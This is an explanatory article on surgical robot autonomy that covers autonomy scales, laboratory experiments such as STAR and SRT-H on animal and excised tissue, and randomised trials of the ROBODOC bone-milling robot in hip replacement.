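# Should AI surgeons be given greater autonomy when they outperform human surgeons?

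## What does it mean for a surgical robot to act on its own?

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that positions or moves an instrument in or against a patient's body. Surgeons first used one in 1985, for brain biopsies. The best known today is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 da Vincis worldwide and more than 10 million procedures performed with them.

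A da Vinci surgical robot moves its instruments only when a surgeon moves the controls. Other robots mill bone or cut away prostate tissue while the surgeon watches, and research groups have trained neural networks to perform steps of soft-tissue operations on animal organs. If such a machine proved safer and more successful than surgeons, hospitals would have to decide whether to let it work with less human approval, supervision or presence. For operations on soft tissue such as bowel or gallbladder, a robot that outperforms surgeons is still largely hypothetical, because the strongest results come from animals and from organs outside the body. But people already call very different machines "autonomous", and much of the disagreement about them begins with that broad use of the word.

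### The parts of an operation

Cutting is only one part of surgery. Before removing a gallbladder (cholecystectomy), somebody has to decide whether to operate at all, given the patient's symptoms, age and other illnesses. Somebody then has to choose between open surgery and laparoscopy (using a camera and long thin instruments through small holes), decide where any holes should go, and plan what to do if scarring hides the anatomy. During the operation, the surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears the tissue around its duct and artery, clips and cuts both, and peels the gallbladder off the liver. Throughout, somebody has to watch for problems such as a torn vessel or a bile leak and deal with them, if necessary by opening the abdomen.

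In practice these parts overlap. Before clipping anything, the surgeon has to reach the critical view of safety, which means clearing enough tissue to be sure that the two structures running into the gallbladder are its own duct and artery, and that neither is the main bile duct. The surgeon makes this judgement in the middle of a manual task, and a machine that dissected neatly but judged wrongly could do serious harm. Nagy and Haidegger rank surgical tasks by how much of the situation the performer has to grasp. Debridement, the clearing away of damaged tissue, requires little more than perceiving what is there. Suturing requires understanding the scene. Stopping an acute bleed ranks highest because it requires anatomical and clinical knowledge and some idea of what will happen next.

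### Robots under remote control

In teleoperation, a surgeon at a console watches the camera picture and moves a pair of hand controllers, and the robot's instruments inside the patient follow. The computer may scale the motion down or filter out tremor, but the surgeon controls every movement.

Onlookers can easily mistake a surgeon-guided robot for an autonomous one, as a recent experiment shows. In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego reported that it had removed gallbladders from two live pigs using humanoid robots, small commercial machines with a head and two arms. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) mentions in its text, but not in its headline, that surgeons guided the robots.

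*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controlled by a senior surgeon at a console, using two hand controllers, a foot pedal and a headset that showed the view from inside the abdomen. The robot's hand followed the surgeon's after about 156 milliseconds, slightly more than the 150 milliseconds considered desirable in earlier studies of surgical robots. Surgeons made the openings in the abdomen. No clip applier fitted the robot, so the team moved one robotic arm aside and clipped the duct and artery by ordinary laparoscopy. The staff had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation, which involved 56 minutes of active work at the console, and four times in the second, which involved 32. The second pig had minor bile spillage and bleeding from the liver bed, which the team controlled with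 suction and electrocautery.

UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, describes one of the two operations as the work of a "robot-robot team". But according to the paper, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled tissue aside in the first operation, and a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both.

The software did automate one task. A laparoscopic instrument has to pivot about the hole in the abdominal wall, or it will drag on the patient's tissue. The da Vinci enforces this pivot mechanically, but the humanoid has no such mechanism, so a program located the hole using visual markers and kept calculating a wrist position that would put the instrument's tip where the surgeon wanted it. This was difficult. In bench tests, the tip strayed an average (root mean square) of 1.3 millimetres from a straight line and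 10.4 millimetres from a circle. The task was real automation, but the surgeon at the console still made every surgical choice.

A few months earlier, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues had used the same model of humanoid to hold the endoscope while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses (*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, 2026). They noted that the robot met only the physical demands of the job and that its human operator supplied the thinking "for now".

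### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers and surgeons usually describe autonomy on a numbered scale, an idea they took from self-driving cars. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) call their scale Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR). Level 0 is surgery without a robot. The other levels divide the work as follows, with the number of robots Lee and colleagues found at each level, counting only those cleared for sale by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

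| Level | Planning and choosing | Carrying out | Cleared robots, to December 2023 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon does both | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot steadies, guides or restricts it | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon selects a task and supplies the settings | The robot runs a preprogrammed action | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
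| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient; the surgeon picks or revises one | The robot carries out the plan and monitors the surroundings | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants |
| 4. High autonomy | The robot picks the best plan; the surgeon approves it | The robot can finish the procedure without help, though it may ask for it | 0 | None |
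| 5. Full autonomy | The robot does both, without approval | The robot handles the whole procedure, complications included | 0 | None |

In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself while a surgeon watches and can stop it or take over. This is possible at Levels 2, 3 and 4. Nagy and Haidegger point out that at Level 2, recognising and solving an adverse event is entirely the surgeon's job. From Level 3 upwards, the robot must detect unexpected events too, and either deal with them or hand over to the surgeon, so its reaction speed starts to matter for safety.

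Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and found 49 distinct robots, about 86% of them at Level 1. Besides the TSolution One, the Level 3 robots were one for prostate biopsies and the ARTAS, which harvests hair follicles for transplants. All three do narrow jobs, and none has to separate layers of soft tissue while avoiding vessels, as a surgeon does in a cholecystectomy.

The count is limited because one researcher did the screening, the search ended in December 2023, and the definition of a surgical robot excluded machines that treat tumours with radiation, since they make no incision. Lee and colleagues also rated each robot by the highest level that any of its functions reached, so a robot's level is a poor guide to how much of an operation it performs. The TSolution One, for example, counts as Level 3 for planning and milling, even though a surgeon still opens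 the joint, exposes the bone and closes the wound.

Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the grounds that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description would make it pointless to classify the systems by autonomy, but it doesn't fit well with the seven machines that Lee and colleagues place at Levels 2 and 3. A surgeon who watches a milling tool follow a plan can stop the tool, which is much less control than guiding it.

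The scale also doesn't show whether a robot uses artificial intelligence. A robot can reach Level 2 or 3 by following a program that engineers wrote or by using a learned policy, a neural network trained on examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Lee and colleagues found only two robots whose FDA submissions reported machine learning, which helped with tasks such as steering the camera, measuring distances and matching the robot's coordinates to the patient's body. Manufacturers advertised machine-learning features on three more, including the ARTAS. So most of the autonomy that had reached hospitals by 2023 was the older, programmed kind, and experience with it applies only partly to robots whose movements no engineer specified.

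### Four functions in place of one number

A single number does not show which parts of the work the machine has taken over. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, describes a finer method in its technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017). The report starts from a 2012 definition by the International Organization for Standardization, in which autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The working group behind the report thought this definition could need refinement. The report's own method breaks a task into four functions: monitoring the state of the patient and the equipment, generating options for what to do, selecting one, and executing it. Each function can be performed by a person, a machine, or both together. The report describes several ways to score the result, from a plain yes or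 no for each function to a weighted scale.

The TSolution One makes a good test case, since Lee and colleagues describe what it does and what is left to the surgeon.

The machine generates most of the options. Its planning software works out a procedure to suit the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon can revise it.

Selecting stays with the surgeon. The robot does not cut until a person has settled on a plan.

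Executing belongs to the robot, which removes the bone without a hand guiding the tool.

Monitoring is awkward to classify. The surgeon supervises by watching a screen and the cutting tool. The robot follows its planned path, but it cannot tell one type of tissue from another, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024). If a ligament lay where the plan showed bone, nothing in that description suggests the robot would detect it. Humans therefore do most of the monitoring that protects the patient.

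The ARTAS and the TSolution One are both classed as Level 3, but they differ in monitoring, the function that a supervisor would most like to hand over. Lee and colleagues' definition of Level 3 includes constant monitoring of the surgical environment, with updates to the plan. The ARTAS comes close to that, since it tracks hair follicles and adjusts when the patient moves. The TSolution One meets the definition on planning and execution but arguably falls short on monitoring.

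### The scales disagree

Other authors rate the same machines differently. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026), a perspective article by surgeons in Germany and France, puts both bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 of a similar six-level scale. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Lee and colleagues do not rate eye lasers, but their definition of Level 2, two levels lower, almost exactly fits a procedure in which the surgeon supplies the settings for a preprogrammed action.

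Gumbs and colleagues ask who alters the tissue, and in both procedures the machine does. Lee and colleagues ask who makes the plan, who chooses it, and whether the robot could finish without help. The second test seems better for deciding how far to trust a machine by itself. By that test, Level 4 is too high a rating for a bone-milling robot that cannot recognise what it is cutting. Still, the difference between Levels 3 and 4 is smaller than it looks. At Level 3 the surgeon picks from the robot's proposals, and at Level 4 the surgeon approves the robot's pick. When the software offers a single plan and a busy surgeon accepts it, an observer could hardly tell the two levels apart.

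Authors also disagree about the bottom of the scale. A 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics*, the source of most later versions, placed teleoperated robots at level 0, according to the blog post *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017). Lee and colleagues moved them to level 1 and reserved level 0 for surgery without a robot. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues, who follow the 2017 version, list the da Vinci at level 0 on its approval in 2000 and at level 2 for a tongue operation in 2005. In the same table, they list ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot, at level 0 in 1992 and level 2 in 2000. Readers therefore need to know the scale and the task to interpret a claim that a robot "has reached level 3".

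Even a perfectly consistent autonomy scale would leave out difficulty. Nagy and Haidegger add separate ratings for the task and for the surroundings, which range from training boards through rigid bone to living tissue that moves and changes shape during surgery. Bone holds still and keeps the shape it had in the scan, which helps explain why robots were milling it long before anyone could trust one to remove a gallbladder, and why a high autonomy level in orthopaedics is poor evidence about abdominal surgery. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure and that no level captures it fully.

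### More steps, more decisions or less supervision

When people propose "more autonomy" for a surgical robot, they may want it to carry out more steps, make more decisions, or work with less supervision. A machine can gain any one of these without the others. A robot that removed an entire gallbladder while a surgeon stood ready to stop it would carry out many more steps than any cleared robot does, under as much supervision as before. A bone-milling robot that chose the implant's position, instead of only proposing one as it does today, would make an extra decision without performing any extra steps. At the opposite extreme, a heart pacemaker does one small thing, but it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician watching. Gumbs and colleagues rate it at level 5 "in all but name".

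The benefits people hope for from autonomy require different kinds of it. Nagy and Haidegger want robots to take over monotonous, time-consuming subtasks so that the surgeon can concentrate on the critical ones, which only requires automating steps. IEC lists handling more complex data as a possible benefit, which suggests a role in decisions. The San Diego team cites a shortage of surgeons and patients who go untreated. A robot that performs every step does little to relieve that shortage if a surgeon has to watch the whole operation. Only less supervision would free the surgeon for another patient, and that depends on permission as well as capability. A hospital could own a robot able to finish an operation alone and still insist on a surgeon in the room. It would have some reason to, because the robot's good record under supervision may be partly due to surgeons catching its mistakes in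 time.

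## What have autonomous surgical robots done in the laboratory?

Laboratory robots have sewn bowel together in live pigs, clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders outside the body, cut imitation tumours out of imitation kidneys, and divided the appendix in live rabbits. People did some of the work in all of these experiments, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which part they did.

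Engineers have built autonomous surgical robots in two ways. In planned control, programmers write a procedure in which the software measures the tissue, calculates where the instrument should go, and moves it there. In learned control, a trained model produces the movements. Engineers often train this model on recordings of people doing the task, a method called imitation learning. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the field as having begun with planned control and moving towards learned control.

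### Sewing bowel to a plan

A team at Children's National Health System in Washington and Johns Hopkins University built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) for anastomosis, the joining of two hollow structures such as two ends of bowel. Surgeons in the United States do this more than a million times a year, and the join can leak. Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016) reports complications such as leakage in nearly 20% of colorectal surgeries. Evenly spaced stitches help prevent leaks, and a machine should be good at spacing them evenly.

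Bowel is hard to suture because it stretches and slides as the needle pulls on it. To follow the moving tissue, STAR used a near-infrared camera to track fluorescent markers along its edges and a 3D camera to record its shape. Software calculated a line of stitches, and a robot arm with a suturing tool placed them. In the first version, fixtures held the bowel steady outside the animal's body, and an operator monitored every sub-step.

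The team tested this version on excised pig bowel and on four live pigs. Five surgeons did the same job by open surgery, by laparoscopy and with a teleoperated robot. The researchers measured stitch spacing, the pressure at which the join leaked, how much the join narrowed the bowel, how often the needle had to come out again, and the time taken. According to Children's National's *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, STAR's stitches were more regular and its joins withstood higher pressure. Needle errors did not differ significantly between the methods. All four pigs survived without complications. STAR took 35 to 57 minutes, much longer than the eight minutes for open surgery but within the 30 to 90 minutes that laparoscopic joins take in patients.

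The abstract of *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Azad Shademan and colleagues, 2016), which reported these tests, calls the outcome "superior to surgery performed by expert surgeons". That is true of stitch spacing and leak pressure, but these are surrogate measures, meaning stand-ins for what happens to a patient. Tests on four healthy pigs cannot show that fewer patients would suffer a leak. The robot also often needed the operator's help. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) later reported that this first STAR completed only 57.8% of its stitches without an adjustment.

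Saeidi and colleagues moved the work inside the abdomen, where the robot had to operate through small openings while the pig's breathing shifted the bowel. Their version worked as follows:

1. The operator started the planning from a screen. A small neural network followed the markers and detected the moment when breathing paused and the tissue lay still.
2. The software measured the tissue and drew up two plans. One spaced the stitches evenly, and the other added stitches at the corners, where a tight seal is hard to get. It predicted whether the tool would collide with the tissue and discarded plans that would not work.
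3. The operator chose and approved a plan.
4. The robot placed a stitch, waited while an assistant cleared the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight.
5. The cameras measured the tissue again. If it had moved more than 3 millimetres from the plan, the robot asked the operator to start a new one. Otherwise it suggested carrying on.
6. If a stitch missed or caught only one layer of bowel, the operator shifted the tool slightly and repeated it.

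This is roughly Level 3 on the LASR scale, since the robot proposed plans and monitored movement while a person chose the plan. The operator still had to notice bad stitches. The neural network was used only to detect whether the tissue was still, and it was right about 90% of the time in live pigs.

The comparison with surgeons was again small. On synthetic bowel, STAR made five joins, while surgeons made four by ordinary laparoscopy and four with a da Vinci. STAR then joined the bowels of four live pigs, which lived for a week afterwards, with a surgeon's manual laparoscopy as the benchmark. Saeidi and colleagues report that STAR was more consistent and more accurate in both settings, and that it did more than 83% of the suturing by itself. However, *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* (Avram, Lazăr and colleagues, 2023) reports that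 STAR placed only 66.28% of stitches in the live pigs correctly at the first attempt. About one stitch in three therefore needed another try, and the joins that scored better than the surgeons' were made by the robot with a person correcting it.

In 2016 Peter Kim, a surgeon at Children's National, said that with the right partner some of the technology could be used on patients within two years. Years later, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review of robots for chest operations, still describes STAR as preclinical and as the most advanced example of its kind.

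### Learning to clip and cut

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do part of a cholecystectomy without programming its movements. Axel Krieger, an engineer on the team, had also worked on STAR. SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer) has two transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. It runs on a research version of the da Vinci and uses an ordinary surgical camera plus two small cameras mounted on the instruments, so it needs no fluorescent markers.

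SRT-H puts three clips on the gallbladder's duct and cuts it, then does the same to the artery. The team divided this into 17 tasks. The first is to grasp the neck of the gallbladder, and the other 16 are placing the six clips, making the two cuts, and returning the instrument to its starting position after each clip or cut.

Long sequences are hard for robots because each task is another chance to fail. Suppose a robot succeeded at each task 97% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all 17 tasks about 60% of the time (0.97 to the power of 17). To complete them all 95% of the time, it would need a 99.7% success rate on each task. On the project page for *SRT-H*, the team makes the same argument without the numbers and concludes that robots should be able to recover from small mistakes, because no amount of training will remove them all.

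SRT-H therefore splits the work between two learned policies. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the timing. Every three seconds, the high-level policy looks at the five most recent camera frames and produces three outputs:

- a task instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right";
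- a flag, which is on if the robot needs to correct itself.

The system passes the low-level policy the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off. The low-level policy combines that instruction with the camera images to generate about two seconds of movement for the arms. Then the high-level policy runs again on new camera images. Because the instructions are in words, a person can follow which step the robot is attempting and correct it in words. But a person can't tell from an instruction to clip the left tube exactly where the clip will land.

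*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which included about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, recorded on 34 pig gallbladders in roughly 20 hours of footage. To record a recovery, the person at the console deliberately put the instruments in a bad position, such as where a missed grasp would leave them, and then showed how to correct it. The team set the flag to "on" for the recoveries and "off" for everything else, so that the low-level policy learned how to behave in each case.

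The demonstrators gave about 540 demonstrations per organ, far more than would have been possible if they had clipped and cut every time. They used clips that would not latch and stopped the scissors before they closed, clipping or cutting for real only on the last repetition.

Hansen and colleagues say that SRT-H learned from demonstrations by two research assistants who were not clinicians, coached by a surgical resident, and that one of the assistants recorded the demonstrations on 31 of the 34 organs. The Robot Report, a trade publication, writes instead that SRT-H learned by watching videos of university surgeons. The policy learned from both video and records of how the robot's arms moved. Imitation can make a robot steadier or more consistent than the people it copies, but by itself it gives the robot no obvious way to learn better surgery than they know.

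Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H ex vivo, on organs removed from the body. It completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before, without human correction, though eight successes are too few to rule out a sizeable failure rate. The team's videos show mistakes in which the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, the clip applier overshot its target, or the gripper missed the gallbladder. Each time, the high-level policy issued a correction and the robot recovered. The robot also kept working when the team used red dye to imitate blood, a condition absent from its training.

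*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy named the right next task 97% of the time and was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was needed. It chose the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time. The robot still finished the task on every organ, probably because frequent checks let the policy replace a poor correction within a few seconds.

The team also ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. They removed the corrective instructions, the cameras on the instruments, a round of fine-tuning for the high-level policy, and the division into two policies. According to the abstract, the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions.

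The team compared SRT-H with only one surgeon, an expert. The robot moved its instruments less and more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. The team had altered the instruments for this test so that they went through the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The test therefore compared movements and could not show whose clips would have held or who would have damaged less tissue. It is weak evidence for Johns Hopkins's description of the robot's results as comparable with an expert surgeon's.

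People also did more than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. The robot paused for them to load clips and swap tools. More importantly, Hansen and colleagues say that people dissected each organ to the critical view of safety before recording anything, so they had already made perhaps the most important judgement in the operation. A third robot arm held the gallbladder in place and a clamp stopped bile from leaking. The team also rejected about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. If the team prepared and selected the eight test organs in the same way, the experiment shows that SRT-H can clip and cut two clearly exposed tubes in a normal gallbladder that doesn't bleed or move with breathing.

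SRT-H is hard to place on the LASR scale. It decides what to do next and corrects itself without a surgeon's approval, which goes beyond the preprogrammed actions of Level 2. But a Level 3 robot proposes a plan for the surgeon to approve, and SRT-H produces no such plan. Kim and colleagues describe it as having "step-level autonomy".

### Handling a needle and thread

Clipping and cutting require much less dexterity than suturing, according to *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group that overlaps with the SRT-H team. The group created a public benchmark for laboratories to test their policies on the same suturing task with the same equipment. The robot has to pick up a loose needle, pass it from one gripper to the other, drive it through both sides of a wound in a surgical training pad, pull the thread through and tie a knot. Their dataset has 1,890 demonstrations,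 including 454 recoveries.

Haworth and colleagues tested how accurately learned policies could place a stitch. A person marked the entry and exit points on the camera image, and the researchers marked the same points on the pad in ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light. The robot could not see the ink, so it relied on the marked image. Afterwards the researchers measured under ultraviolet light how far the stitch was from the ink. Each policy made ten attempts.

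| Policy | Target marked? | Needle through both sides | Thread pulled through | Average error at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, trained without a pretrained vision-language model | Yes | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.3 mm |
| ACT | No | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.2 mm |
| π0, a general-purpose robot model pretrained on much more data | Yes | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.0 mm |
| π0 | No | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3.9 mm |

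Marking the target made both policies more accurate. They completed the stitch less often, but with ten attempts each, the drop could be chance. π0 still did poorly despite pretraining on a great deal of other data. When a policy failed at a task, a person reset the equipment before the next task, which would be harder in a patient. Even the best version in the table failed to pull the thread through in one of ten attempts on a pad that lay still, and a bowel join takes many stitches. STAR did not face most of these problems because it had a motorised tool built for suturing.

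### From dead tissue to live animals

Part of the difficulty is a shortage of recorded demonstrations by surgical robots. Bao and colleagues note that collections usually contain a few hundred to a few thousand, because each demonstration needs a robot, a trained operator and a prepared task. Surgical video is plentiful, but it doesn't include the commands that moved the instruments.

Bao and colleagues used video anyway, starting with a model that had learned from surgical video to predict what the camera would show next. They then trained it on a fixed set of demonstrations to produce robot movements as well. Its average success rate across four tasks was 77.8%, compared with 63.5% for the same model without the surgical video. The tasks were simulated exercises such as peg transfer, so the result supports the training method but provides little evidence of how such a robot would handle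 living tissue.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected their data in the operating room for *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They built a small sensor unit that fits on the shaft of an ordinary laparoscopic instrument and records its angle, its depth and how far its jaws are open. A surgeon can therefore produce training data for a robot while operating by hand as usual. The paper is a preprint from Seoul, and several of its authors, including the first, are affiliated with the company Rosota.

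The team began with rabbit cadavers and used 533 demonstrations to compare 31 policy designs in a simulator. One comparison revealed a problem that could affect other learned robots. The policy contained a large network already trained to interpret images, and the team varied how many of the network's last layers, or blocks, could change during surgical training. They ran each version 16 times and counted violations, meaning runs in which the instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from the port, the opening it must pivot around.

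| Blocks allowed to change | Error when predicting a surgeon's movements | Runs with a violation | Runs that lifted the appendix and gripped it for cutting without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The more closely a policy matched the surgeon's recorded movements, the more dangerous it was when it controlled the instruments. With 16 runs per version, the small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the rise from 6% to 69% very probably isn't. A developer who chose the policy with the lowest prediction error would have chosen the least safe of the five. A learned policy's score on recorded data is therefore poor evidence of how it will operate, and someone has to test it on the task itself.

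Yee and colleagues picked the version with one adjustable block and retrained it from scratch on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits. They then let it operate on four other live rabbits, using two robot arms and an electrosurgical tool, which cuts tissue with electric current. They believe this was the first time a learned policy had activated such a tool in a living body. They acknowledge that another group had already trained policies in simulation and used them on a live animal, but only for assisting tasks (pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and clipping) and without electrosurgery.

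The policy completed the job in three of the four rabbits without the surgeon touching the instruments. Each time, it grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought in the cutting instrument and divided the tissue, in 15 to 34 seconds. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed whenever the current was on, and the instruments stayed within 0.84 millimetres of the port. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot as the surgeon handed over control, before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation, with no gross abnormality.

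In these operations, the surgeon positioned the instruments, checked that the starting position resembled those in the demonstrations, and pressed a key to indicate which of four phases the policy was in. Yee and colleagues had planned to use a second network to identify the phase from the video, but in the live rabbits its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. It would be dangerous for the network to signal that the robot was ready to cut while the robot was still reaching for the appendix, so the surgeon took over this task.

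The Seoul network failed badly when the images changed, and SRT-H could have the same problem in a live animal because its high-level policy has a similar function. That policy identified the next task correctly 97% of the time, but only on excised organs. The two systems differ in many ways, so SRT-H might do better.

Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. They found that training on cadavers reduced a policy's error on recorded live operations when it also learned from only a quarter of the live demonstrations, but made little difference when it learned from half or more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team never let a policy trained only on cadavers operate on a live rabbit, and they measured the same kind of error that had misled them in the simulator.

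### Combining learning with a plan

A planned system can show a surgeon what it is about to do, as STAR did before each round of stitching, but it relies on markers, special cameras and a procedure that programmers worked out in advance. Haworth and colleagues say such systems are precise but often struggle with new situations and with recovering from errors. A learned policy can handle more varied situations and recover from errors, but it has no complete plan for anyone to inspect before it moves.

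*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that combines the two to remove kidney tumours. A partial nephrectomy takes out the tumour with a thin layer of healthy tissue around it and leaves the rest of the kidney. Cutting into the tumour may leave cancer behind, but cutting too far from it removes healthy kidney unnecessarily. The deepest cuts are the hardest, because the surrounding tissue hides the tumour and the kidney has changed shape since the scan.

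Kilmer and colleagues use machine learning to locate a kidney tumour and conventional software to plan the cuts. Before the operation, they simulate how the patient's kidney could bend and separate, and train a neural network on the simulations. During the operation, a depth camera captures the visible surface, and the network infers the hidden tumour's position. The software then plans the next cut, a person checks the plan, and the robot carries it out. After the cut, the system images the tissue again and updates its model of the anatomy. The human check matters more here than in suturing because a surgeon can see a missed stitch, but a cut into a tumour often goes unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later.

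The robot removed eight tumours in a row from gel kidneys modelled on patients' scans, making 77 cuts without cutting into a tumour. It aimed to leave 6 millimetres of healthy tissue around each tumour and was off by 1.61 millimetres on average. Surgeons leave tumour at the edge of the cut in about 5.5% of real partial nephrectomies, but results from eight gel kidneys don't show that the robot would do better. The experiment simulated open surgery with the kidney already exposed, and left out clearing the surrounding fat, clamping the blood vessels and repairing the kidney afterwards.

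## How have robots that already cut tissue on their own fared in patients?

Robots have been cutting into patients with no hand guiding the tool since 1992, when orthopaedic surgeons began using ROBODOC, a machine that mills bone for artificial joints. ROBODOC and its successor, the TSolution One, carry out a plan that a surgeon has approved. Surgeons have compared ROBODOC with manual surgery in several randomised trials, some with ten years or more of follow-up. The robot usually placed implants more accurately, but in most of the trials its patients were no better off in the long run, and in one they did clearly worse.

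### Milling a hip

In a hip replacement, the surgeon removes the ball at the top of the thigh bone, hollows the shaft (normally with hand rasps), fixes a metal stem inside it, and puts an artificial cup in the socket. A poorly placed stem can work loose or leave one leg longer than the other, so many people expected that a robot milling an exact cavity would give patients better hips.

Dungy and Netravali (2016), in *Active Robotics for Total Hip Arthroplasty*, describe how the TSolution One does this. Netravali worked for the robot's maker, Think Surgical, and Dungy was a paid consultant to the company. The operation goes as follows:

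1. Planning software turns a CT scan into a 3D model of the hip. The surgeon chooses the implant and sets its depth and angles.
2. The surgeon opens the hip from behind, dislocates it, holds the muscles aside with retractors, and fixes the thigh bone rigidly to the robot with a pin.
3. The surgeon touches a series of points on the bone with a probe. The software uses them to match the real bone to the scan, a step called registration.
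4. The robot mills the cavity along the planned path, which takes 5 to 15 minutes. If a sensor detects that the bone has shifted, the robot pauses until the surgeon has registered the bone again.
5. For the socket, the robot holds the cutting tool at the planned angle while the surgeon does the cutting.

The surgeon therefore decides what to remove and where, and the robot works alone for only a few minutes of the operation. During those minutes, the surgeon has to keep soft tissue out of the tool's path or stop the machine, because the robot cannot tell bone from muscle (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017, *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*).

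### Better fit, more dislocations

Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to surgery with the ROBODOC robot or by hand, using the same type of implant in both groups. Robotic surgery did much better on the measures that engineers had hoped to improve. Patients' legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 centimetres after robotic surgery and 0.96 centimetres after manual surgery. The implant's stem was also closer to parallel with the bone, with an average deviation of 0.34 degrees after robotic surgery and 0.84 degrees after manual surgery.

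Patients recovered less well after the robotic operations. Of the 61 whose robotic operations were completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip (the ball slipped out of the socket), compared with 3 of the 80 manual patients. Eight of the 61 needed revision surgery (a repeat operation on the implant) for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp. No manual patients needed revision for those reasons, though two did for infection. The robotic operations also took longer, averaging 107 minutes against 82.

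The robot's patients scored better on one scale of hip function at six months and on two at twelve months. By two years, the groups were level on all three scales.

Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on muscle damage. In every revision operation, the surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle at the side of the hip that keeps the pelvis level during walking. A robot can mill a nearly perfect cavity in an operation that injures the surrounding muscle, and measuring the implant's fit would not reveal the injury.

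Surgeons began 74 robotic operations but had to finish 13 of them by hand because the system failed. Honl and colleagues counted dislocations only among the other 61 patients, which may make the robot look slightly worse than it was. But even if none of the 13 had dislocated a hip, the rate among everyone assigned to the robot would have been 15%, still about four times the manual rate.

Accounts of this trial vary. Dungy and Netravali report the better alignment and leg length, and better hip scores once the revision cases are excluded, but they don't mention the dislocations or how many patients needed revision. A later review, *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, reports nine robotic revisions, while Honl and colleagues' abstract reports eight for dislocation or limping. The ninth may have had another cause.

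### The other hip trials

Nobody should judge ROBODOC on one trial. Dungy and Netravali summarise four other randomised comparisons, none of which showed comparable harm in their account.

| Trial | Hips, robot and manual | Better with the robot | Worse with the robot | Hip function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65 and 62 | Implant fit and position; no fractures of the thigh bone during surgery, against 3 | Longer surgery, more blood loss | No difference |
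| Japan, two centres | 78 and 78 | No fractures, against 5; less blood loss | 19 minutes longer | Better at 2 years |
| Japan, one centre | 75 and 71 | Leg lengths differed by at most 12 mm, against 29 mm | None listed | Better at 2 and 3 years, no difference at 5 |
| Trial of short stems | 24 and 25 | Stem alignment and leg length | None listed | No difference at 2 years |

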